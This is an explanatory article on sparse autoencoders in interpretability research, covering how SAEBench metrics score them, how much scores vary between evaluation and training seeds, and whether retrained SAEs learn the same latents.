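# Reproducibility and variance of scores on sparse autoencoder benchmarks

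## What sparse autoencoders are and how benchmarks score them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites each internal state of a larger one, such as a language model, as a sum of a few parts from a long list. Researchers hope that each part will mean something to a person. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior. Researchers have proposed many SAE designs and choose between them largely by benchmark scores. The gaps between those scores are often small, so it matters how much a score would change if somebody repeated the measurement or trained the same kind of SAE again.

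### From activations to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that SAE researchers use heavily, this vector has 2,304 entries.

Individual neurons in a language model are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space rather than its own neuron. With more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles, so the concepts interfere with each other. The interference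 is tolerable because only a few concepts are present at any one time.

An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write as

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $h$ is a longer list of numbers, one for each latent (a unit of the SAE). ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent is either active, with a positive value, or off. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction that belongs to one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, the rebuilt activation. In the standard design, training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

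$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by $\lambda$, a number the researcher picks. A higher $\lambda$ makes the SAE use fewer latents and reconstruct the activation less accurately.

For example, suppose activations have two entries and the SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder measures how far an activation points along each direction and adds biases of −2.5, −2.5 and −0.5; the decoder has no bias. For a token with activation (1.5, 2.0), the measurements are 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. Adding the biases gives −1.0, −0.5 and 2.0, and ReLU sets the negative values to 0, so only the third latent is active. The decoder returns 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which misses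 the original by (0.3, 0.4), a squared error of 0.25. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.20, and the loss is 0.45.

More training could lower that loss. If the third latent rose to 2.5, it would rebuild the activation exactly, with a penalty of 0.25. The first latent at 1.5 and the second at 2.0 would also rebuild it exactly, but with a penalty of 0.35. So the loss is lower when one latent rebuilds the activation than when two are combined to rebuild it, whether or not the language model itself uses that one latent's direction.

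One latent is active on this token. An SAE's L0, the usual measure of sparsity, is the average number of active latents per token, measured over many tokens, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

### Latents are not features

A feature is a concept or direction that researchers suppose the language model uses. A latent is a unit the SAE learned, which may or may not capture a feature. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) make this distinction in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, but much of the literature does not. Bricken and colleagues call the learned units features. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call them "dictionary features" and hope they will match the network's unknown true features.

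A latent can be specific to a concept without being complete. For example, Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, so the latent is quite specific. But in a handful of random examples, it stayed off at the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent fired in exactly those places.

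*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes feature absorption. In its example, one latent looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it does not activate on "short". A second latent, specific to that word, represents the first letter instead, and experiments that switched latents off showed that the model relies on this second latent to identify the letter. A broad latent in a small SAE can also break up into several finer ones in a larger SAE, which *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls feature splitting.

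### The main designs

SAE designs differ mostly in how they keep the number of active latents down. Five of them come up again and again in work on scores:

- ReLU: the standard design above, in which the penalty on the latents' values does the work.
- TopK: keeps the K largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so that no token has more than K active latents.
- BatchTopK: keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens. The average stays at K, but, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, complex inputs can have more active latents and simple ones fewer.
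- JumpReLU: learns a separate threshold for each latent and passes its value on only above that threshold.
- Matryoshka: trains nested sets of latents, in which each smaller set must rebuild the activation without the rest. The aim is to learn broad and narrow concepts side by side.

### Why every score is a proxy

SAEs are hard to grade because nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric they could rely on, like held-out loss in most machine learning, but found none satisfactory. One candidate, the total information in the SAE and its data taken together, did not generally correlate with how interpretable the latents seemed. They used several signals instead: reading latents by hand, counting how often latents fire, reconstruction error, and toy models whose true features they knew.

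Most later work settled on measuring how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations at a given L0. This trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity is easy to compute but can mislead. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with infinitely many latents and an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and still give no insight into the model. They treat a good trade-off as necessary but not sufficient.

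Every score on a real language model is a proxy. It measures something a good SAE ought to do, such as putting a known concept into a single latent, but doesn't show whether the SAE found the model's own features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial data with features chosen in advance, so an SAE can be checked against them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) argues that SAE designs advance through small comparisons on these proxies, with later work building on whichever variant won. The gains add up if the proxies rank SAEs reliably; otherwise, researchers work on changes that only look better and miss real improvements.

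### SAEBench

Most of the evidence on this question comes from SAEBench, which *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the standard benchmark for SAEs. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager led the fifteen authors, who did the work within MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, on a grant from Open Philanthropy. One of the fifteen, Chanin, later audited the benchmark. The project's web page, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), dates the beta release to December 10, 2024 and version 1.0 to March 2025. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that summer.

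SAEBench is a set of metrics and a collection of SAEs to test them on. The paper puts the collection at over 200, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the full count as 252, which covers every combination of seven designs (the five above plus Gated and P-annealing), three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents), six levels of sparsity and two language models (Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M). The SAEs take their input from one middle layer of each language model. They were all trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in score should come from the design and not from the data. But the collection has only one SAE for each combination, with no repeats from other random seeds, so it cannot show by itself how much a score depends on randomness in training.

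Karvonen and colleagues set five requirements, including that "all metrics must be deterministic and reproducible". They chose not to combine the metrics into one overall score. The metrics differ in scale and amount of noise, and any weighting would be arbitrary.

### What the metrics measure

SAEBench has eight metrics. One is a version of the old reconstruction test, called loss recovered. It replaces the real activation with the SAE's rebuilt one and checks how well the language model still predicts the next token:

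$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the rebuilt activation, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activation set to zero. A score of 1 means that using the rebuilt activation leaves the loss unchanged.

Sparse probing tests whether a concept with known labels, such as the language of a text or a person's profession, is represented by just a few latents. The evaluation picks the k latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative texts, trains a simple classifier on those latents alone, and reports its accuracy on new texts. The published version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, with k set to 1, 2 or 5.

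After the paper came out, the SAEBench library added a second version of the test, sae-probes, which covers 113 datasets. It also uses cross-validation to tune the classifier's regularization (which limits overfitting), testing several strengths on held-back parts of the training data.

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. In one task, the training texts contain only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier can use gender to guess profession. The evaluation then switches off the top N latents that track gender and measures how much accuracy on profession recovers in balanced texts. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and a classifier trained on profession without the bias reaches 0.90, switching off the latents has closed half of the gap, so SCR is 0.5.

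Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. The evaluation switches off the top N latents for one class and measures how much each classifier's accuracy drops. The score for that class is the drop for its own classifier minus the average drop for the others. If the dentist classifier loses 0.20 in accuracy and the others lose 0.02 on average, the score for dentists is 0.18. A score near zero can mean either that the latents mattered to no class or that they mattered equally to all of them.

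RAVEL is a test of whether changing latents alters one attribute of an entity and leaves the others alone. The evaluation might copy some latent values from Tokyo to Paris, to see whether the language model then places Paris in Japan while still naming French as its language. The cause score measures how well the intended change works, the isolation score measures how well the other attributes survive, and the disentangle score is the average of the two. (The appendix to Chanin's paper describes the isolation and disentangle scores the other way round, but his results fit the average: 0.676 for cause, 0.736 for isolation, 0.706 for disentangle.)

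The automated interpretability score, or autointerp, uses language models as judges. One model, the explainer, writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it. Another, the scorer, uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of those predictions over a sample of 1,000 latents.

The remaining two metrics are absorption, which measures failures like the one on "short", and unlearning, which tests whether suppressing latents can remove hazardous biology knowledge without harming other knowledge. Chanin's audit leaves both out. Absorption measures one fault rather than general quality, and unlearning needs chat models, while the other metrics use base models.

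SCR and TPP scores depend on N, the number of latents that the evaluation switches off. SAEBench computes them for values of N up to 500. Karvonen and colleagues mostly discuss N = 20, whereas Chanin treats N = 10 as the standard setting. On one SAE with 65,000 latents, Chanin found an average SCR of 0.174 at N = 10 and 0.263 at N = 20. Anyone comparing SCR scores from two papers first has to check which N each paper used.

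### Four things "reproducible" can mean

Calling an SAE score reproducible can mean at least four things, and evidence for one provides little information about the others.

In the narrowest sense, a score is reproducible if the same SAE gets the same score when someone evaluates it again. The SAE's weights stay fixed, but the evaluation samples texts and latents at random, so the score can change with the random seed. The resulting spread is reseed noise. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one SAE and found that reseed noise ranged from a fraction of a percent of the score to more than a third of it, depending on the metric.

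Training-seed noise is the spread in scores across new training runs that use the same recipe. Training starts from random weights, and because the problem is non-convex, it can settle on many different solutions. Different starts can therefore lead to different latents even with identical data and settings, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes. Reusing the old seed does not guarantee an exact copy either. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) reports that retraining with the same seed reproduced the variance figures to within 1.8 percentage points, but the result was not identical bit for bit. Retraining to measure this noise can be inexpensive. In the comments on *SAEBench*, the forum announcement by Rager, Karvonen and colleagues (2024), Karvonen put the price of training six SAEs with 16,000 latents each on Gemma-2-2B at about one dollar, for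 a shorter run of 200 million tokens.

The same SAE can also score differently when another team evaluates it with different software, datasets or settings. Chanin compared his averages with the scores the SAEBench team published for an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs. On sparse probing with one latent, his average was 0.756 and the published score was 0.760. On SCR with 500 latents, he got 0.302 against 0.344, a gap slightly larger than the standard deviation of his repeat runs (0.037).

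In the broadest sense, a claim is reproducible if it holds up when another team tests it with its own SAEs. A claim such as "Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better" could fail on another language model even if every score behind it repeated to the third decimal place. There is some evidence of this in SAEBench, where the Matryoshka advantage on SCR appears on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M.

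The project's team also reversed one of its own early results. In the beta release, ReLU SAEs suffered less from absorption than newer designs. After the team improved its ReLU training recipe and trained a new set, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all. Karvonen and colleagues believe the first result came from a high share of dead latents, which never activate. Rerunning the absorption metric on the old SAEs would probably not have revealed the problem.

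### Measuring the spread

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation. For n scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ with mean $\bar{s}$ it is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

Suppose five runs of one evaluation give 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74. The mean is 0.72. The squared deviations add up to 0.0010, dividing by four gives 0.00025, and the square root of that is about 0.016. A typical run therefore scores one or two hundredths above or below the mean.

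The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean, here about 2.2%. It has no units, so it allows rough comparisons between metrics on different scales, but it depends on where a metric's zero lies. If the five scores above are accuracies on a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing would score 0.50, and only the mean's 0.22 margin over guessing reflects anything about the SAE. The standard deviation is about 7% of that margin.

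Scores close to zero distort the CV in the opposite direction, by inflating it. On the SAE with 65,000 latents, Chanin found a standard deviation of 0.010 for TPP at both N = 10 and N = 500. The mean score was 0.025 at N = 10 and 0.345 at N = 500, so the CV was 39% and 2.8%, respectively.

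## Evaluating the same SAE twice

Karvonen and colleagues wanted SAEBench to return the same score every time, which a fixed random seed ensures. But the choice of seed is arbitrary, and another seed would have given a different score. To measure how much scores vary with the seed, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on each of four public SAEs, leaving their weights unchanged and using the seeds 42, 123, 456, 789 and 2024.

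Two of the SAEs are from Gemma Scope and take their input from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, one with about 16,000 latents and the other with about 65,000. The other two have about 32,000 latents each. One takes its input from GPT-2 small, an old and much smaller model from OpenAI, and the other from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. RAVEL ran only on the Gemma SAEs, because SAEBench has no RAVEL data for the other two models. The whole experiment took about 40 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor, and the language model that writes and grades explanations cost about $30.

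Chanin also turned off caching. By default, according to the *SAE Bench* documentation, some evaluations save the language model's activations to disk, and later evaluations can reuse setup work such as trained classifiers. This saves a lot of time when testing many SAEs. But a second run that loads the first run's activations also uses the first run's texts, so the two scores would look closer than they should.

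### What the seed changes

Every one of these evaluations samples some data, and most also train something on it. Chance can enter at these points:

- Sparse probing draws 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts for each task. The training texts determine which k latents the classifier gets to use, so a new sample can change the latents as well as the classifier.
- The sae-probes version averages over 113 datasets, so an unlucky sample in one of them matters less.
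- SCR and TPP use the same sample sizes as sparse probing. They train their classifiers on small batches of 16 texts, then pick the N latents that matter most to a classifier. A slightly different classifier can put different latents in the top N.
- RAVEL trains a mask that selects which latent values to copy from one entity to another. It uses 7,000 examples for training and 3,000 for testing.
- Autointerp draws 1,000 latents and tests each explanation on 14 texts, ten of them random. The explainer and scorer add some variation of their own, though less than the total: with the same 1,000 latents in every run, the standard deviation on the larger Gemma SAE fell from 0.004 to 0.002.

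### Results for one SAE

These are Chanin's results for the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents. The last column gives the smallest gap between two SAEs, each evaluated once, that is unlikely to be reseed noise. Chanin's table of these thresholds leaves out TPP at N = 10, so the entry here comes from applying his formula to his standard deviation.

| Metric | Mean | CV | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
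|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.008 | 0.031 |
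| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 39% | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.010 | 0.039 |

TPP's CV is 39% at N = 10 because the mean score is close to zero. Switching off 10 of 65,000 latents lowers the target classifier's accuracy by only about 2.5 percentage points more than it lowers the other classifiers' accuracy. The standard deviation is about the same as for sparse probing with one latent. The CV is also a poor guide to which N is least noisy, since it falls from 39% to 23% between N = 10 and N = 50 while the standard deviation doubles.

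Sparse probing scores are three times as noisy with one latent (k = 1) as with five, and the choice of test texts explains only a small part of the difference. For a classifier that is right 72% of the time, the sampling error on 1,000 test texts is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1000), or about 0.014. Averaging over 35 tasks would reduce this to 0.0024 if the tasks were independent, but some share texts, so the real figure is probably a bit higher. The same calculation gives 0.0019 for k = 5, not far from the 0.003 that Chanin measured. At k = 1 he measured 0.009, nearly four times the expected value. The extra noise probably comes from the choice of latent. If two latents separate the training texts about equally well, which one the classifier uses depends on the training sample, and the two may perform quite differently on the test texts. Swapping one latent matters less when the classifier uses five.

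RAVEL's disentangle score varies far less between runs than the two scores it averages, cause and isolation, which have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If those two varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but Chanin measured 0.001. So in runs where cause is high, isolation must be low by almost the same amount. This makes sense because a mask that copies more latents tends to be better at changing one attribute and worse at preserving the others. The seed seems to affect where the mask ends up on that trade-off much more than how good the trade-off is.

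### How large a gap has to be

When a researcher evaluates two SAEs once each, noise from both runs affects the gap between their scores. If the runs are independent and equally noisy, the gap has twice the variance of a single score, and its standard deviation is √2 times as large.

With a known standard deviation, 95% of gaps between two equally good SAEs would fall within 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard deviations of zero. But Chanin had to estimate the standard deviation from five runs, and the estimate, s, could be too low. The usual correction replaces 1.96 with a larger number from the t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution when there are few runs. Five runs give four degrees of freedom, for which Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student’s t-Distribution* lists 2.776. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

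$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

If two SAEs had the same average score over all possible seeds, their scores from one run each would differ by more than this only about 5% of the time.

A gap of 0.005 on sae-probes with k = 5 is too small to show that either SAE is better, because the standard deviation is 0.002 and the threshold is therefore 3.93 × 0.002 = 0.008. With k = 1, the same gap is borderline. Chanin's threshold there is 0.004, but he calculated it from a standard deviation rounded to 0.001. A CV of 0.2% on a mean of 0.763 implies a standard deviation of at least 0.0011, which puts the threshold between 0.0045 and 0.0059.

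A gap of 0.05 on SCR with N = 500 is below the threshold of 0.086, though it is 14% of the average score and would look like a solid improvement in a paper. The standard deviation of the score is 0.022, so the gap is only 1.6 times its own standard deviation (0.05 / (0.022 × √2)). By the t-table, two equally good SAEs would differ by at least that much in nearly one comparison out of five.

A metric with a low CV can still fail to distinguish SAEs, because their scores may also be close together. On SCR with N = 10, the two Gemma Scope SAEs average 0.174 and 0.287, a gap more than three times the threshold. On sae-probes, which is much less noisy, they both average 0.763 with k = 1, and with k = 5 the gap is 0.006, just under the threshold. On TPP with N = 10, the gap is 0.012, less than a third of the threshold. Chanin considers single runs of sparse probing reliable for almost any plausible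 comparison. That seems too generous for k = 1, where these two SAEs differ by 0.034 and the threshold is 0.035.

The formula's 5% error rate applies to each comparison separately. SAEBench's seven designs make 21 pairs, so if all seven were equally good, about one pair would pass the threshold by chance on average.

The threshold can instead be too strict when both SAEs are evaluated on the same texts, as often happens with caching on. A difficult sample then tends to lower both scores, so some of the noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.5 across seeds, the threshold for SCR with N = 500 would drop from 0.086 to 0.061. Chanin used the same five seeds for all four SAEs, so the correlation could be roughly estimated from the individual scores, but his tables include only means and standard deviations.

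### Averaging over several seeds

Running each SAE with S seeds and comparing the averages makes the threshold smaller. The variance of each average is the single-run variance divided by S, and there are now 2S − 2 degrees of freedom, because both sets of runs help to estimate the noise. Chanin's formula for this case is

$$|\Delta|_S^* = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \times s\sqrt{2/S}$$

He then gives the threshold as roughly 1.6s for three seeds and 1.0s for five, which does not match the formula. Three seeds give four degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.776 × √(2/3) = 2.27s. Five seeds give eight degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.306 × √(2/5) = 1.46s. The printed values match the t-value divided by √S, so he seems to have dropped the √2. The correct thresholds are about 40% higher, and reaching 1.0s would take about nine seeds per SAE, not five.

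The error is large enough to change conclusions. Suppose two SAEs differ by 0.04 on SCR with N = 500, averaged over three seeds. That difference exceeds the 0.035 threshold from the printed multiplier but not the 0.050 threshold from the correct one. The single-seed thresholds in Chanin's main table are not affected, since he kept the √2 there.

For two seeds, the formula gives a threshold of 4.30s, which is higher than for one. This is because the single-seed threshold uses the s from Chanin's five runs, while the multi-seed formula estimates s from the new runs alone, and two runs per SAE give a very imprecise estimate of noise. Using Chanin's s for two seeds would give 2.78s instead.

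The two Gemma Scope SAEs are a real case close to the 0.05 example. On SCR with N = 500, their five-run averages are 0.351 and 0.302, a gap of 0.049. Their standard deviations are 0.022 and 0.037, which combine to about 0.030, so the five-seed threshold is 0.044. The gap exceeds the threshold by only 0.005, and a researcher who had run each SAE once could easily have missed it or even seen the opposite order.

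### How well five runs measure the noise

A standard deviation from five runs is a rough estimate. Chanin gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6s to 2.9s for the true value, which for SCR with N = 500 is 0.013 to 0.064. The broad differences between benchmarks still hold, since SCR's standard deviation is about ten times that of sae-probes, but five more runs could easily change the order of the first few rows in the table.

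The t-value allows for this uncertainty on average, over many repetitions of the whole experiment, but it can't correct any one estimate. If Chanin's five runs on some metric happened to give unusually similar scores, his threshold for that metric is too low, and everyone who uses it will make the same mistake.

The noise also depends on the SAE. These are the standard deviations for all four:

| Metric | Gemma, 65,000 latents | Gemma, 16,000 latents | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
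|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Autointerp | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

In Chanin's results, the standard deviation differs between SAEs by much more than he says. He puts the difference at up to about a factor of two, and gives SCR with N = 10 as his example. But on SCR with N = 500, the GPT-2 SAE's standard deviation is more than eight times the Llama SAE's, and on TPP with N = 50 the ratio between the smaller Gemma SAE and the Llama SAE is similar.

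Estimates this rough will vary somewhat by chance. If four SAEs were equally noisy, the largest of their four estimated standard deviations would be more than about 4.5 times the smallest in one experiment out of twenty. The factor of two on SCR with N = 10 is well within that range, so it may not reflect a real difference between the SAEs. A factor of eight is harder to attribute to chance. Differences in average score do not explain it either. On TPP with N = 50, the GPT-2 SAE and the larger Gemma SAE have nearly the same mean (0.088 and 0.094), but the Gemma SAE's standard deviation is more than three times as large.

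So a threshold from one SAE can be badly wrong for another. On SCR with N = 500, the single-seed threshold would be 0.028 for the Llama SAE, and a gap of 0.05 would count as reliable. For the GPT-2 SAE, the threshold would be 0.24, which is more than that SAE's average score of 0.222. Chanin recommends calculating the threshold from the SAE's own standard deviation when the comparison needs care. Five SCR runs, at 20 to 40 minutes each on an H100, would take 1 hour 40 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes.

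## Whether retraining finds the same features

Retraining an SAE from a different random seed can change which latents a researcher would read, name or switch off. Two SAEs can have similar benchmark scores but quite different latents, so the overlap between latents has to be measured separately. The best-known results look hard to reconcile. One study found that two runs shared only 30% of their latents, while another measured a similarity of about 0.80 between runs.

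### Matching latents from two runs

Latents have no natural order. A second run that learned the same latents as the first would almost certainly have them in different positions, so researchers have to pair up latents from the two runs before comparing them.

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two latents' decoder directions. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The simplest method pairs each latent with its nearest neighbor in the other SAE, but then several latents can end up with the same partner. Most studies use one-to-one assignment instead, in which the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, average the similarity over all the pairs and call the result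 the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two SAEs with m latents each, whose decoder directions are $a_i$ and $b_j$, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)}|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

where π ranges over all one-to-one pairings.

For example, suppose SAE A has three latents with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and SAE B has three with directions (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.96, 0, 0.28) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosines are:

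| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A3 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

A1 is the nearest neighbor of both B1 and B2, but it can be paired with only one of them. The best of the six possible pairings is A1 with B2, A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. The three cosines add up to 2.36, so their mean, the PW-MCC, is 0.79.

Another option is to count the pairs with a cosine above a cutoff such as 0.7, which two of the three pairs pass, or 67%. A stricter count also applies the cutoff to the encoder directions, which determine what activates each latent. Suppose the encoder directions lead to the same pairing, with cosines of 0.75 for A1 and B2, 0.50 for A2 and B1, and 0.60 for A3 and B3. Only A1 and B2 pass both cutoffs, so the SAEs share 33% of their latents. The same two SAEs can therefore score 0.79, 67% or 33%, depending on the measure. *Stable and Steerable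 Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports close variants of all three measures.

### Thirty percent shared, or 0.80 similar

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use the strict count, in which a latent is shared if the encoder and decoder pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the starting weights. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

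Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. Between two SAEs, 58% of the latents in one were missing from the other. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in one were still missing from all the others, and this share seemed to be leveling off above zero. Training a few more SAEs would therefore continue to produce new latents.

Song and colleagues trained seven designs on 500 million tokens each, with three seeds per setting on Pythia-160M and two on Gemma-2-2B. For each design, they reported results at the sparsity setting with the highest PW-MCC. TopK scored highest on both models, with a PW-MCC of 0.818 on Pythia with 16,384 latents and 0.790 on Gemma with 65,536.

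Much of the gap between the two studies comes from how they count shared features. In one pair of TopK SAEs on Pythia, Song and colleagues found that 13,640 of 16,383 matched features had a decoder cosine above 0.58. They don't report how many were above 0.7, but their binned counts and the mean of 0.818 imply a share between about 54% and 83%. Requiring the encoders to agree as well would lower this share, perhaps to near Paulo and Belrose's 42%.

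In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got a figure in the same range from a much larger experiment. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted a latent as reappearing in another run if any latent there had a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

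The counting rule doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between the two studies, though. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia experiment, the average similarity was 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder pairings agreed and 0.33 for the rest. The average over all latents must therefore be below 0.72, compared with 0.818 for Song and colleagues. This comparison is rough because Paulo and Belrose's averages seem to include encoder cosines.

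The SAEs also differed in several ways:

- Size: Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs had twice as many latents, and they found that overlap fell as SAEs got larger. This isn't universal. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of latents that almost never reappeared rose from 6% to 47% at one layer of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% at one layer of GPT-2.
- Sparsity: Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with a larger K. Song and colleagues' best Pythia result was at K = 20, the smallest value they tried.
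- Training length: Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training, and they trained on 16 times as many tokens. This should have made their figure higher, so it can't explain the gap.

The two results are compatible because an average similarity of 0.80 can include many latents with no close partner. In Song and colleagues' data, these tend to be the rarely active ones. Latents active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51, while the most active group averaged 0.96. A researcher can therefore be fairly confident of finding a common latent again after retraining, but a rare one may well be missing.

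### Whether ReLU or TopK is more stable

Findings conflict on which SAE design gives more repeatable latents. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU and Gated SAEs than for TopK, and report that the difference remained at equal sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU more stable. Song and colleagues found the opposite, as did *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which tested SAEs on the image model DINOv2.

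| Study | Model | Measure | TopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Latents that reappear in at least 95% of other runs | 52% | 81% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | PW-MCC | 0.818 | 0.474 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | PW-MCC | 0.790 | 0.572 |
| *Beyond SAEs* | DINOv2 | Mean correlation coefficient | 0.88 | 0.75 |

There is good reason to expect ReLU SAEs to be more stable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves that two TopK SAEs can both reconstruct a signal perfectly with almost unrelated latents, even when the signal lies along a single direction v. For example, let u and w be directions at right angles to v and to each other. One SAE could have the latents 0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u, which add up to v. Another could have the same latents with w in place of u. Both would reconstruct v exactly, but the cosine between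 a latent from one and a latent from the other would be only 0.25.

If K is at least 2, training a TopK SAE doesn't favor a single latent along v over either of these pairs, since all of them reconstruct the signal perfectly. The ReLU penalty is lower for the single latent, because the values in each pair add up to twice as much. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise suggest that penalties of this kind rule out some of the near-equivalent solutions. They also found that, with about the same number of active latents, the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance in GPT-2's activations (83%) than the TopK SAEs did (89%).

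Song and colleagues' low ReLU scores are probably due in part to dead latents, which are unlikely to point the same way in two runs. Their ReLU SAEs had more dead latents than their TopK SAEs. But the ReLU SAEs in *Beyond SAEs* had no dead latents and still scored lower. Differences in training recipe may also matter, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that one of the two designs is more stable.

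Song and colleagues also support TopK with a theorem that two TopK SAEs must learn the same latents, up to order and scale, if both reconstruct the data perfectly, the data are varied enough, and no two different sets of K latent values ever produce the same output. These conditions don't hold exactly in practice, and they present their language model results as empirical evidence rather than as a consequence of the theorem.

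### How much similarity chance produces

Even random latents have some similarity after matching. With thousands of candidates to choose from, any direction will have a neighbor that points roughly the same way. If two SAEs each had m random directions in d dimensions, the average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbor would be at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}$$

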